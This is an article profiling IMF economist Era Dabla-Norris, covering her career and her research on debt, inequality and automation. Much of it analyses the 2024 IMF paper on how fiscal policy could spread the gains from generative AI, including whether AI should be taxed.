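# Era Dabla-Norris, IMF economist: career, research and work on generative AI

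## Education and posts at the International Monetary Fund

Era Dabla-Norris is an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a Washington-based organisation that lends to countries in financial difficulty and advises its member governments on economic policy. She is a deputy director of the Fiscal Affairs Department, whose staff analyse public finances and advise governments on them. According to her undated IMF staff biography, she leads the department's work on fiscal policy and AI, as well as the *Fiscal Monitor*, the IMF's flagship report on public finances.

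Her views on AI matter largely because the department advises the officials who would have to rewrite tax and benefit rules if software takes over paid work. Governments may then collect less tax from wages and owe more to people without jobs. She co-wrote a 2024 paper on fiscal policy and generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content). The IMF has since turned to transformative AI, meaning AI able to do so many tasks that it would reshape the whole economy, and held a workshop on it in December 2025. Dabla-Norris came to the subject from public finance, after two decades of papers on taxes, debt, growth and inequality.

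### The terms of the trade

IMF staff follow fiscal trends around the world and advise member countries on them directly, according to the IMF's *Fiscal Policies*. Fiscal policy is what a government does through taxes, spending and borrowing. A government's deficit is the amount it spends in a year beyond what it collects. Public debt is what it owes from past borrowing. Economists usually state debt as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, because a larger economy can carry a larger debt.

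Whether that share rises or falls depends mostly on the interest rate on the debt, the growth rate of the economy in money terms, and the primary balance, which is revenue minus all spending except interest. If a government owes 100 percent of GDP and pays 4 percent interest while the economy grows by 3 percent, interest adds 4 points to the debt ratio and growth subtracts about 3. The government then needs a primary surplus of about 1 percent of GDP to keep the ratio steady. At 5 percent interest, it needs about 2 percent. The required surplus is roughly (r − g) × d, where r is the interest rate, g the growth rate and d the debt ratio. Faster growth, from AI or anything else, reduces the surplus needed.

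Long-run growth comes mainly from productivity, or output per unit of input. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Governments try to raise productivity through structural reform, a lasting change in the rules of an economy, such as those for labour, trade, banking or new businesses. Automation, the use of machines or software for tasks that workers used to do, can also raise productivity, but it may shift money from labour income (what people earn from work) to capital income (what owners earn as profits, dividends, interest and capital gains). Social protection supports the incomes of people who lose out, through public programmes such as unemployment insurance and cash transfers. Active labour market policies help people into work through training subsidies or job matching. The timing of automation's effects depends on diffusion,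 the spread of a technology through firms, sectors and countries after its invention.

### From Delhi and Texas to the IMF

Dabla-Norris earned a master's degree in economics from the Delhi School of Economics and a PhD in economics from the University of Texas at Austin. Her official biographies don't include the years she received these degrees or joined the IMF.

In 1999 the IMF published *The enforcement of property rights and underdevelopment*, a 22-page working paper from the Fiscal Affairs Department by Dabla-Norris and Freeman. It models why poor countries can stay poor. Enforcing property rights costs money, which has to come from a working market economy, so the model has more than one equilibrium. In one, the state enforces property rights and trade flourishes. In another, weak enforcement discourages business, and the economy then lacks both the means and the incentive to improve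 enforcement. Dabla-Norris and Freeman concluded that two countries with the same endowments may have very different economic outcomes. The paper doesn't establish when the IMF hired her, because outside researchers also publish in the series.

Before May 2021 she became a division chief in the Fiscal Affairs Department. According to an undated note by CEPR, a European network of economists, she worked there on structural reform and productivity, income inequality, fiscal risks and how population changes affect government budgets. She also led research on tax compliance and productivity using administrative data, the records that governments routinely collect.

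She then moved to the Asia and Pacific Department as a division chief and mission chief for Vietnam. She held both titles by 27 May 2021, the date of the IMF's profile *Era Dabla-Norris*. A mission chief leads the IMF's team for one country. Under Article IV of the IMF's founding agreement, staff hold talks with each member, usually every year, and then send a report to the Executive Board, whose directors represent the member governments. The IMF's *Vietnam 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) contains the staff report from one such round, a press release with the Board's views and a statement by the director for Vietnam.

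Dabla-Norris led the talks for Vietnam's 2022 consultation from 4 to 20 April (IMF, 2022). Her team met senior officials of the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank. The team expected inflation of 3.9 percent by the end of the year and thought growth was more likely to fall below its forecast than to exceed it. It also urged structural reforms to reduce obstacles to business, especially for small and medium-sized firms, and mismatches between workers' skills and jobs. These reforms were close to the subjects she had worked on in Fiscal Affairs. While in the Asia department, she also led its work on fiscal and productivity questions across the region.

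Dabla-Norris stopped leading the Vietnam team sometime between her April 2022 visit and June 2024, by which time Paulo Medas was leading it, according to the IMF (2024). She was probably back in Fiscal Affairs by then. The Brussels think tank Bruegel, on its page *Era Dabla-Norris*, links her to an event on 26 June 2024 about a *Fiscal Monitor* chapter on innovation.

After her return, she was first assistant director and then deputy director, but the biographies date neither appointment. The World Economic Forum's *Era Dabla-Norris* gives the newer title in its heading but the older one in its text, which apparently was not updated. The older text shows that she was already leading the *Fiscal Monitor* as assistant director. She signed an article as deputy director in March 2026, and *Beneath the Surface of Resilience, IMF Warns of Rising Debt* (Curcio, 2026) gives her that title in its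 report of a briefing in Bangkok on 14 October 2026.

### The *Fiscal Monitor*

The *Fiscal Monitor* comes out twice a year, timed to the spring and autumn meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. Its forecasts use the same database as the IMF's general economic forecasts. According to the *Fiscal Monitor* (2025), staff start their near-term forecasts from governments' announced budgets, adjust them where they disagree with a government's economic assumptions, and include the measures they think likely to take effect.

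The October 2026 edition is titled *Taxing Better to Boost Growth*, but its launch focused mainly on debt. Rodrigo Valdes, the director of Fiscal Affairs and Dabla-Norris's superior, told reporters that fiscal risks were rising while many governments did little about them, and that the governments most at risk should act before markets forced them to (IMF, 2026). IMF staff expect global public debt to pass 100 percent of GDP before 2030, according to Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026).

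Dabla-Norris told the Bangkok briefing, as Curcio reported, that yields on the government bonds of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, had risen about 120 basis points (1.2 percentage points) since the end of February. The average rate that governments pay on their debt lags behind the market, because existing bonds keep their terms until they mature. The IMF expects that average to reach 3.7 percent by 2031, up from 2.3 percent in 2021, according to AsiaOne's *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation* (2026). The lag is also getting shorter, as close to 30 percent of the debt of the G7 and Spain now matures within a year. AsiaOne attributed the rise in yields partly to stronger-than-expected AI growth, along with oil prices, inflation and demand for investment. AI therefore affects government debt through both economic growth and interest rates.

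The tax analysis in the same edition covers how governments can increase growth without giving up revenue. Firms charge value-added tax (VAT) on sales and can reclaim it on purchases, but where the rules block refunds, the tax adds to costs at each stage of the supply chain. Full refunds and fewer exemptions would bring a welfare gain of 0.26 percent of GDP on average and 0.8 percent at most, according to Lawder (2026), in *IMF research shows better tax system design can raise revenue*. Corporate tax reform offers larger gains. Typical systems raise the cost of capital by 15 to 20 percent, partly because firms cannot deduct the full cost of their investments. If firms could deduct that cost immediately, while the state still taxed profits above a normal return, the capital stock would be 6.4 percent larger in advanced economies and 8.2 percent larger in low-income ones, and GDP would be 2.1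 to 2.7 percent higher. These are long-run estimates, and Valdes claimed only that such reforms help ease the fiscal problem.

Dabla-Norris also speaks publicly about the report. In April 2026, as fuel prices rose, she told reporters that governments had been "much more restrained" in their response than during the 2022 energy crisis (Fortune, 2026).

### Public debt and public trust

Her fullest recent statement on debt is *High Debt, Hard Choices* (Dabla-Norris and Valdes, 2026), an article for the IMF's quarterly magazine. She and Valdes argue that governments used to be able to put off choices about who pays for what by borrowing cheaply, but no longer can. Global public debt stood at 93.9 percent of GDP in 2025, and they expected it to pass 100 percent by 2028. Ageing makes the problem worse, since advanced economies have about three workers for each retiree, down from four in 2000,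 and are heading for two by 2050. They argue that debt can leave the young better off when it pays for infrastructure or education, or averts a deep recession, but that too much recent debt paid for current consumption.

The article's evidence on trust comes from a survey that Dabla-Norris ran with Francesco Bianchi and Salma Khalid, published as a working paper in 2025. In 2024 they asked 27,000 people in 13 countries about public debt and what they expected their governments to do about it. Only about 42 percent understood that raising taxes or cutting spending would reduce a deficit, and more than 60 percent underestimated their own country's debt. People who trusted their government were 20 percent more likely to believe its policies would stabilize or reduce the debt, and 17 percent more likely to expect those policies to leave them better off. Worry about the debt was widespread whether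 or not people trusted their government.

Dabla-Norris and Valdes conclude that governments must earn trust before voters will accept painful reforms. They recommend open budgets, independent fiscal councils like the Dutch one, and fewer special tax regimes and pension privileges. The survey figures only partly support this conclusion. They show that trust and optimism go together, which would also happen if people came to trust a government because they already liked its policies. The measure of trust is also crude, because it counts respondents who neither agreed nor disagreed that government "can be trusted to do the right thing" as distrustful. The findings on what people get wrong about debt are firmer, and a government can act on them without knowing whether trust leads to optimism or the reverse.

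*Fiscal Discourse and Fiscal Policy*, a 2024 working paper Dabla-Norris wrote with two others, studies what political parties promise about public money. The March article cites it for the claim that party platforms in many democracies had come to favour higher spending and deficits well before the pandemic. She also edited *Debt and Entanglements*, a book on government debt between the two world wars.

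### Whose views these are

IMF economists sometimes publish their own views rather than the IMF's official position. *Finance & Development*, the magazine that ran *The Debt Reckoning* in March 2026, prints a notice that opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect IMF policy. Staff Discussion Notes, which are IMF papers on policy questions, also present their authors' views and not the IMF's official position. The 2024 paper on generative AI was a Staff Discussion Note.

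Flagship reports work differently. The disclaimer in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the sister publication of the *Fiscal Monitor*, attributes the report's views to IMF staff and not necessarily to the Executive Directors or their governments, although staff revise the text after the directors discuss it. Dabla-Norris leads the *Fiscal Monitor* and is responsible for it, but a team writes it, so a sentence in it does not prove what she personally thinks. The IMF gives its views as an institution mainly through its Board, as in the press release that closes a country consultation.

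Views published as personal can be close to official ones. The director and a deputy director of Fiscal Affairs signed the March article, and its warnings about debt and interest are similar to those Valdes gave at the October launch. Readers can fairly take it as the thinking of the department's leadership, despite the notice in the magazine. The 1999 paper, the debt survey and the March article all list their authors alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't show who did what.

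## Studies of reform, inequality and automation before generative AI

Between 2013 and 2020, Dabla-Norris co-wrote several IMF studies on what makes countries more productive and who benefits from economic growth. The best known, a 2015 paper on inequality, is also the one whose main finding other economists have disputed most.

### Which reforms suit which countries

In *Anchoring Growth*, Dabla-Norris, Ho and colleagues (2013) studied which of a broad range of structural reforms raise productivity in emerging and developing economies. Incomes in these countries were far below those in rich countries. An IMF article on the study (2015) adds that global economic conditions had become less favorable to them and that demographic changes would hold back their growth. More of their growth would therefore have to come from productivity.

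According to the study, poor countries can gain a lot by raising farm productivity, building up capital quickly and spreading existing technology through industries that employ many people. Middle-income countries need workers and capital to move more easily within and between industries, and they need firms that can use methods requiring more knowledge and skill.

A simple example helps explain the difference. Suppose a farm worker produces 1 unit a year and a factory worker produces 4. In a poor country where 70 percent of workers farm, average output is 1.9 units. If a tenth of the workforce moves from farms to factories, the average rises to 2.2, a gain of 16 percent, although nobody has become better at either job. In a middle-income country where only 10 percent of workers farm, the same move raises the average from 3.7 to 4.0, or 8 percent, and leaves no farm workers to move. Further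 growth has to come from making factories and offices more productive, which is harder and depends on things like competition, education and research.

### Income shares and growth

Two years later, Dabla-Norris, Kochhar and colleagues (2015) asked in *Causes and Consequences of Income Inequality* whether a country's income distribution affects how fast its economy grows. Earlier IMF work had used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 (or 100, on the scale used below) when one person receives all of it. The market Gini measures incomes before taxes and government transfers, and the net Gini measures them afterwards. Because a rise in the Gini doesn't show whether the rich pulled ahead or the poor fell behind, Dabla-Norris and her colleagues also looked at the share of income going to each fifth of the population.

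The data cover up to 159 countries from 1980 to 2012. The model estimates a country's growth from its initial income, its previous growth and one measure of inequality. It also includes a fixed term for each country, to account for lasting differences such as geography, and one for each period, to account for worldwide shocks. The estimates below show how growth changes, in percentage points, when each measure rises by one point.

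| Measure of inequality | Change in growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Net Gini | −0.067 | 0.034 |
| Income share of the poorest fifth | +0.381 | 0.165 |
| Share of the second fifth | +0.325 | 0.146 |
| Share of the middle fifth | +0.266 | 0.152 |
| Share of the fourth fifth | +0.060 | 0.180 |
| Share of the richest fifth | −0.084 | 0.044 |

If the poorest fifth's share of income rises from 6 to 7 percent in a country growing by 3 percent a year, growth rises to 3.38 percent, assuming the estimate applies to the yearly growth rate. After five years the economy has grown by about 18.1 percent instead of 15.9 percent, so GDP is nearly 2 percent higher than it would have been. If the richest fifth's share rises by one point instead, growth falls to about 2.92 percent and GDP after five years is about 0.4 percent lower.

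Adding the two effects doesn't give the result of moving one point of income from the richest fifth to the poorest. Each estimate comes from a separate regression that includes only one group's income share and doesn't identify which groups lose when that group gains. One point is also a much bigger change proportionally for the poor, raising their share by a sixth in the example.

The paper concluded from the estimate for the richest fifth that the benefits of higher top incomes "do not trickle down". That estimate is less certain than the one for the poorest fifth. Its 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the standard errors, runs from −0.17 to just above zero, so it narrowly includes zero effect. The interval for the poorest fifth, calculated the same way, runs from about 0.06 to 0.70.

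Inequality could slow growth for several plausible reasons. Poor families may be unable to pay for good schooling or health care, which leaves talent unused. Stagnant incomes can push households into debt and make a financial crisis more likely. Large gaps can also cause political conflict that discourages investment. Some inequality may help growth, though, by rewarding effort and by allowing at least a few people in a poor country to save enough to start a business. Theory alone can't show which effects are larger.

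### Technology, skills and other causes of inequality

The second half of the paper is about the causes of inequality. Its main regressions cover 97 countries and use changes within each country over five-year periods. The measure of technology is the share of computers and communications equipment in a country's capital stock. Other measures include credit to the private sector, foreign assets and liabilities, trade, and how freely firms can hire and fire.

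Across the full sample, technology, looser labour rules and credit growth account for most of the rise in market inequality over about 30 years. Financial globalization played a smaller part, and trade had no clear effect. The average market Gini rose by almost 3 points and would have risen by about half a point more without improvements in health.

A one-point rise in the technology share was associated with a rise of roughly 0.57 points in the market Gini, a larger income share for the top tenth and a smaller one for the bottom tenth. The estimated effect on the net Gini was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taxes and transfers may have offset some of the effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to show this.

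Redistribution in advanced economies offset about two-fifths of the rise in inequality between 1990 and 2012, when their market Gini rose by an average of 5¼ points and their net Gini by 3. In emerging and developing countries, an increase in private credit of 10 percent of GDP was associated with a market Gini about half a point higher, while in advanced economies the difference was close to zero. Dabla-Norris and colleagues suggest that banks in poorer countries lend mostly to large firms and wealthy households.

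The paper also names the skill premium, the extra pay that educated workers earn, as a cause of inequality in advanced economies. New technology can raise this premium by increasing demand for skilled workers and automating simpler jobs. Pay data were scarce, however, so the main regressions instead use average years of schooling among people aged 15 and over. More schooling increases the supply of skilled workers, which would normally push the premium down.

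Taken literally, an extra year of average schooling was associated with a market Gini about 0.75 points higher in advanced economies, with no clear effect elsewhere. The paper reports similar results using actual pay gaps in a smaller group of rich countries, which supports the explanation only for those countries.

The policy advice follows from these differences. Advanced economies should improve skills and make taxes more progressive, partly by relying more on wealth and property taxes and cutting tax relief on capital gains. Poorer countries should widen access to basic education and to banks, and help informal workers into formal jobs.

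### Does inequality actually slow growth?

Inequality and growth could be correlated because inequality slows growth, because growth changes the distribution of income, or because something else, such as a commodity boom, affects both. The 2015 paper used system GMM (the generalized method of moments), a common method for separating these possibilities. It relies on instruments, which are variables that help predict inequality but should have no other connection with current growth.

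System GMM takes its instruments from earlier values in the same data, on the reasoning that an unexpected boom this year cannot have caused inequality ten years ago. It uses past levels of inequality to help predict later changes, and past changes to help predict later levels. These past values must be unrelated to current shocks and must predict current inequality reasonably well.

Aart Kraay, a World Bank economist, challenged the second requirement a few months after the paper came out. In *Weak instruments in growth regressions* (2015), he re-examined four studies that had used system GMM and found strong negative effects of inequality on growth. He found that their instruments were weak, meaning that they predicted inequality poorly. He calculated confidence intervals that remain valid with weak instruments, and these included a wide range of positive and negative effects. He concluded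 that the studies supported no strong claim in either direction.

With one instrument, the problem is easy to write down. If z is the instrument, s is inequality and e is everything else that affects growth, a large sample gives

estimate = true effect + cov(z, e) / cov(z, s),

where cov measures how closely two things move together. Suppose the instrument has a slight unwanted connection with growth, so that cov(z, e) is 0.02. If cov(z, s) is 1, the estimate is wrong by only 0.02. If the instrument is weak and cov(z, s) is 0.05, the error is 0.4, which is larger than the 2015 paper's whole estimate for the poorest fifth. Inequality is prone to this problem because it changes slowly, so past changes contain little information about its current level.

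The fullest reply came from inside the IMF. In *Redistribution, inequality, and growth*, Berg, Ostry and colleagues (2018) expanded an earlier study that Kraay had criticized. In their main model, raising net inequality from the median to the 60th percentile lowers growth by 0.48 percentage points a year. Inequality still had a significant negative effect when they repeated the analysis with different sets of instruments and with a version of the method designed for many weak instruments.

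Berg and colleagues agreed with Kraay that weak instruments make firm conclusions difficult. But they objected that the tests he favoured have little power and so may miss a real effect. They also argued that inequality holds up at least as well as other variables economists routinely use to explain growth. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Kraay disproved the effect, which he didn't claim to do. It is less useful as a defence of the original estimates, because a test too weak to rule out an effect can't be used to confirm one. They themselves wrote that it is hard to draw firm conclusions about cause from such results.

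Jäntti, Pirttilä and Rönkkö (2020), in *Redistribution, inequality, and growth revisited*, later criticized the data Berg and colleagues had used. The database fills gaps in countries' inequality records with estimates, often based on other countries or decades, and they found some of the results implausible. In Bangladesh, for example, taxes and transfers supposedly reduced the Gini by 0 points in 2000 and by 23 in 2010. When they used only observed data, the main sample shrank from 828 observations to 143. Inequality then had a significant negative effect in just one of the four models they re-estimated, and only at the loosest conventional significance level.

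With so few observations, mostly from richer countries, the analysis could easily miss a real effect. But the small sample doesn't fully explain the lack of significance. When Jäntti and colleagues limited the older database to the same 143 observations, the simplest model still showed a significant negative effect. It lost significance only when they switched to the observed figures.

This criticism applies to part of the 2015 paper. Its Gini figures came from the database that Berg and colleagues used, but its income shares came from a separate collection kept by UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute that also supplied the observed data for the 2020 critique. The estimates for the poorest and richest fifths therefore avoid the problem of filled-in Gini figures, but they still depend on system GMM and so still have the problem of weak instruments.

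Studies that look only at changes within countries usually find instead that inequality raises growth in the short run, as Berg and colleagues acknowledge. *Inequality and Economic Growth*, another study based on the UNU-WIDER data, finds that inequality helps growth through investment in physical capital and hurts it through lower education and skills, with the two effects roughly cancelling out. The link between inequality and growth may also vary with a country's initial income, as it does in a model that Lederman and Brueckner estimated in a World Bank working paper.

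Near its end, the 2015 paper warned that inequality and growth could each influence the other. Its summary was bolder and called the poor and the middle class "the main engines of growth". The evidence supports a narrower claim, that countries where the poor receive a larger share of income have tended to grow faster. Nobody has shown convincingly that raising that share would speed up growth. Governments may have good reasons to reduce inequality anyway, but they shouldn't count on extra growth to pay for it.

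### Estimating which jobs machines could do

The inequality paper measured technology for whole countries, so it couldn't identify which workers were most at risk. Dabla-Norris's next project on the subject used data on individuals to examine whether automation threatened women's jobs more than men's. In *Gender, Technology, and the Future of Work*, Brussevich, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2018) estimated that 11 percent of women's jobs and 9 percent of men's were at high risk in 30 mostly rich countries, including about 26 million jobs held by women.

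The estimates were based on what people reported doing at work. The researchers combined information on routine, abstract and manual tasks into an index of how routine each person's job was. Following the same instructions repeatedly makes a job more routine, while solving new problems makes it less so. On average, women did more routine work than men in every sector and occupation. According to an account of a talk by Dabla-Norris at the JVI, a training institute in Vienna, women's work was most routine in eastern and southern Europe and least routine in Scandinavia and central Europe. Differences in routine work also helped explain the gender pay gap.

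To estimate workers' risk of automation, the researchers linked these data to existing estimates of the probability that machines could do each occupation. Two people with the same job title could then have different risks, because one might spend the day entering data while the other dealt with unusual cases. A follow-up paper, *Is Technology Widening the Gender Gap?* (Brussevich, Dabla-Norris and Khalid, 2019), accounted for education, age, literacy and numeracy, and still found that women faced a significantly higher risk. The most exposed women were over 40, had less education, or worked in low-skilled clerical, service and sales jobs.

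The 2018 study also estimated that 180 million women's jobs were at high risk worldwide. This number is much less reliable because it is extrapolated from 30 countries to the rest of the world, where many more women farm or work informally and low wages often make machines a poor investment. All these figures describe what technology could do, but whether employers replace workers also depends on costs, regulation and demand. New technology also creates jobs.

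In *Who will Bear the Brunt of Lockdown Policies?* (2020), Brussevich, Dabla-Norris and Khalid again used similar data on tasks, this time to study the pandemic. They built an index of which jobs people could do from home and estimated that 97.3 million workers in 35 countries, about 15 percent of the workforce, were at high risk of layoff or furlough. Young workers were among those least able to work remotely.

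The automation estimates are now mainly of historical interest. They treated routine work as the most open to automation and abstract work as relatively safe. Generative AI can write, program and analyse documents, which all involve considerable abstract work, so an index of routine tasks now understates the risk to many professionals. The finding about clerical work has held up better. In 2025 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, again found clerical jobs the most exposed, this time to generative AI, and found women more exposed than men.

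Evidence in 2025 on how AI had affected jobs was mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford, found in American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held up. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on earnings or hours in Danish records, even in occupations where many people used chatbots. The American pattern differs from what the 2018 study would have predicted, since that study had found older women to be at particular risk.

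## The 2024 paper on fiscal policy and generative AI

In *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (2024), Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues examined how taxes and public spending could spread the benefits of generative AI and protect people who lose work to it. The paper's seven authors are listed alphabetically, but Dabla-Norris and her IMF colleague Ruud de Mooij led its preparation, according to a note on its second page.

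The paper makes little direct use of her earlier research. It cites the follow-up study on automation and women's jobs, in a footnote about the workers most exposed to AI, but not the 2013 study of structural reform, the 2015 inequality paper or the 2018 study of women's jobs.

### Evidence from industrial robots

Before turning to AI, Brollo and colleagues studied what happened when American employers installed industrial robots between 2000 and 2007. They compared local labour markets in states with more and less generous unemployment insurance, measuring generosity as the maximum benefit multiplied by the time a person could receive it.

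Robots had a similar effect on employment in both groups of states, but wages fell about two-thirds less in the states with more generous benefits. The difference was largest for workers without a college degree, probably because benefits gave people time to find jobs that suited their skills. One additional robot per thousand workers also raised the local poverty rate by 0.3 percentage points, but most of this increase disappeared where cash assistance was more generous.

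States set their own unemployment benefits, though, and generous states may also have stronger unions or higher minimum wages. The analysis controls for local demographics, manufacturing, routine jobs and competition from Chinese imports, but its listed controls don't include union strength or minimum wages. These may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of unemployment insurance.

### How the model works

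The team studied AI using a model of a typical advanced economy with two sectors. Each sector uses workers, traditional capital such as buildings, and automated capital, which can replace workers. In the model, AI makes automated capital more productive in only one sector.

Within each sector, workers and automated capital combine according to

v = [s^(1/η) · n^((η−1)/η) + (1−s)^(1/η) · (A·m)^((η−1)/η)]^(η/(η−1)),

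where n is the number of workers, m the amount of automated capital, A its productivity and s a weight on labour. The last parameter, η, measures how easily firms can swap one for the other, and the paper sets it at 2.5. A firm that minimizes its costs will then choose

m/n = ((1−s)/s) · A^(η−1) · (w/r)^η,

where w is the wage and r the cost of using a unit of automated capital. In the main scenario A quadruples by 2030. If wages and machine costs stayed the same, firms would use 4^1.5, or 8, times as much automated capital per worker. With η below 1, the same improvement would lead them to use less of it per worker, so a lot depends on the assumption that machines replace people easily.

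The model starts with 7 percent unemployment and a 45 percent chance that a jobless worker finds a job within a quarter. Workers can look for jobs in either sector, but those who switch may lack the skills the new sector needs, and firms then have to pay for retraining. Training subsidies reduce that cost.

The model divides households into firm owners, employed workers and unemployed workers. Unemployment insurance replaces half of a worker's previous wage, and losing a job reduces their consumption by 20 to 30 percent. Because workers can't fully insure against this, they save more when layoffs become likely. Their lower spending reduces demand and makes the downturn worse.

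### What happens when a sector loses a fifth of its jobs

In their main scenario, Brollo and colleagues assume that labour in the affected sector falls by 20 percent over about 15 years. They chose the size of the AI improvement to match a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that automation could replace 20 to 30 percent of working time by 2030.

In the long run, output rises and wages are about 15 percent higher. In a milder version, with about half the improvement in automated capital, output rises by 17 percent and labour's share of national income falls by 5 percentage points. Unemployment ends up lower than it began because spending is always split equally between the two sectors. As automation makes the economy richer, people spend more on the other sector's products, and that sector hires more workers.

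During the transition, unemployment rises because workers can't move quickly and firms advertise fewer jobs. The unemployed are the poorest people in the model, and their consumption falls substantially before higher wages raise their benefits. In *AI and Role of Fiscal Policies*, a talk for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, Dabla-Norris (2025) likewise presented automation as eventually improving the economy but hurting the poorest at first.

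The team tested a permanent and a temporary increase in unemployment benefits. The permanent increase raises the share of wages that benefits replace by 1 percentage point. The temporary increase applies only while unemployment is more than a percentage point above normal, and grows as unemployment rises. Both protect consumption, but the permanent increase also discourages job search and leaves people worse off overall. The temporary increase works better, and adding training subsidies reduces the rise in unemployment, limits the fall in wages and moves workers to the growing sector sooner.

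These results depend heavily on the second sector, where AI doesn't improve the machines. If AI could do the work in both sectors, displaced workers would have no obvious place to find jobs, and retraining would help much less. Brollo and colleagues acknowledged that disruption would be most severe if machines quickly became able to do all cognitive work, but their main scenario doesn't cover that case. The government in the model must also pay for benefits with higher labour taxes in the same quarter, whereas many real governments could borrow and spread the cost.

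Existing unemployment insurance is poorly suited to a 15-year transition. Most advanced economies pay it for less than a year, and most American states pay it for no more than 26 weeks. The paper recommends covering more workers, including the self-employed, and allowing enough time for retraining. It also suggests considering wage insurance, a temporary subsidy for displaced workers who accept lower-paid jobs. For now, it advises against unconditional payments to everyone. In poorer countries, where many people work informally, governments would have to rely more on cash transfers.

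### The advice against an AI tax

Brollo and colleagues also used the model to compare two ways of funding unemployment benefits, a temporary tax on labour income and a temporary tax on automated capital. Under the automation tax, firms replace fewer workers and unemployment rises less, but wages are lower because productivity is lower. When workers can change sectors fairly easily, the automation tax leaves society worse off. When changing sectors is hard, it leaves society better off, even if the government places no value on redistribution. A firm that replaces a worker doesn't pay for the worker's benefits or bear the burden of a long job search, and the tax makes it take some account of both.

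The paper nevertheless recommends against a special tax on generative AI, mostly for practical reasons. A tax law would have to identify the assets that displace workers, which is difficult because the same software may replace one employee and help another. Firms could avoid the tax by relabeling their assets or moving their AI abroad. The tax could also slow investment that makes workers more productive. Governments were still struggling with definitions two years later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked what counts as one robot.

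The simulation and the advice are partly compatible. In the model, automated capital is a single quantity that the government can see and tax precisely. Real governments can't do this, so a tax that works in the model could easily fail in practice.

But the advice is firmer than these reasons justify. The paper acknowledges that the case for taxing AI becomes stronger if AI causes worse disruption than past automation did, and it urges governments to prepare for highly disruptive scenarios. Its recommended preparations could have included a temporary automation tax, or at least work on how to define one. The objection that a tax would push AI abroad is also weaker for a tax on use, because a government can tax the AI services its residents buy wherever the computers are.

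Dabla-Norris and de Mooij were blunter in a 2024 IMF blog post, *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of AI to Humanity*. They wrote that "a tax on AI is not advisable" and left out the simulation in which an automation tax did better. They argued that only people, not chatbots, can pay tax. That is true, but it applies equally to the corporate income tax, which they wanted to strengthen.

Dabla-Norris gave reporters a better argument, that countries could strengthen their existing taxes before adding badly designed new ones (Fitzgerald, *Countries need to take 'agile approach' in age of AI, IMF says*). In her 2025 slides, which were closer to the full paper, she showed that taxing automation raises welfare when workers find it costly to adjust, but warned that AI taxes are difficult to implement.

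### Tax breaks for software

The paper is more willing to change existing taxes that encourage firms to replace workers. It compares them using the marginal effective tax rate, which measures how much tax raises the return an investment must earn to break even. If r is the return investors require after tax, δ the share of the asset that wears out each year, τ the corporate tax rate and z the present value of the tax deductions per dollar of cost, the required return before tax is

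p = (r + δ)(1 − τz)/(1 − τ) − δ.

Here 1 − τz is what a dollar of the asset costs after tax deductions, and 1 − τ is the share of earnings that the firm keeps. The marginal effective tax rate is (p − r)/p.

The table applies this to an invented country where investors require 5 percent and the corporate tax rate is 25 percent.

| Investment | Wears out each year | Value of deductions (share of cost) | Return needed before tax | Marginal effective tax rate |
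|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, deducted immediately | 20% | 100% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Building, deducted over decades | 2% | 40% | 6.4% | 22% |
| Software, deducted slowly | 20% | 76% | 7.0% | 29% |

A firm choosing between software and a building that would each earn 6 percent before tax would buy only the software if deduction were immediate. If deduction were slow, it would buy neither, and the tax system would favour buildings.

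Germany, the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore and Hong Kong tend to tax purchased software and computer hardware more lightly than buildings, while most other economies do the opposite. The United States began letting businesses deduct the cost of these assets immediately in 2018, and Germany introduced a similar rule in 2021. Brollo and colleagues suggest that countries favouring labour-displacing assets reconsider their tax breaks. They also warn that very high taxes on software, which are more common in developing countries, could delay useful technology.

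This advice has the same problem of definition as an AI tax, though a milder one. Tax codes already have a category for software, but it includes both programs that help workers and programs that replace them. The paper cites evidence that software on the whole replaces labour, while most machinery complements it, so the category is a rough guide to what replaces workers.

A country could also remove the bias towards software without making software more expensive, by letting firms deduct the cost of buildings immediately as well, as in the corporate tax reform that the October 2026 *Fiscal Monitor* examined.

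### The case for taxing capital income more

The paper's main tax recommendation is to strengthen taxes on capital income, whether or not the income comes from AI. In the European countries it covers, the top tenth of labour earners receive 20 to 30 percent of labour income, while the top tenth of capital earners receive 60 to 95 percent of capital income. If AI moves income from wages to profits, most of the gain will therefore go to a small group.

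The shift could also reduce tax revenue. In the early 1980s advanced economies taxed labour and capital at similar average rates, but by 2018 the rate on capital was almost 10 percentage points lower. With that gap, moving 5 percent of national income from wages to capital, as in the milder AI scenario, would reduce revenue by about 0.5 percent of national income if total income stayed the same. Growth from AI could make up for the loss. A gap in rates also encourages business owners to report their pay as profits.

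Brollo and colleagues recommend higher taxes on capital gains, a supplementary tax on excess profits and better enforcement through the exchange of bank information between countries. They also support the global minimum tax, which would make it harder for companies to avoid higher taxes by moving their profits. More than 140 countries agreed to this tax, under which large multinationals should pay an effective rate of at least 15 percent.

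The paper estimates that cutting the corporate tax rate by 1 percentage point reduces labour's share of income by 0.1 points in advanced economies. This is weak evidence for taxing capital, because the result is significant only at the 10 percent level and the estimate for all 42 countries together is close to zero. The case for taxing capital is much stronger when it is based on who receives capital income and how lightly governments now tax it.

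### Economists who would tax automation

Several economists have found good reasons to tax automation, but mostly at low rates or for a limited time. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, modelled an economy in which older workers in routine jobs can no longer change occupations. A robot tax helps these workers, but a permanent one would discourage younger people from choosing other careers. In a summary for VoxEU, the three economists put the best tax at 7 percent in the first decade, 3 percent in the second, 1 percent in the third and zero after that.

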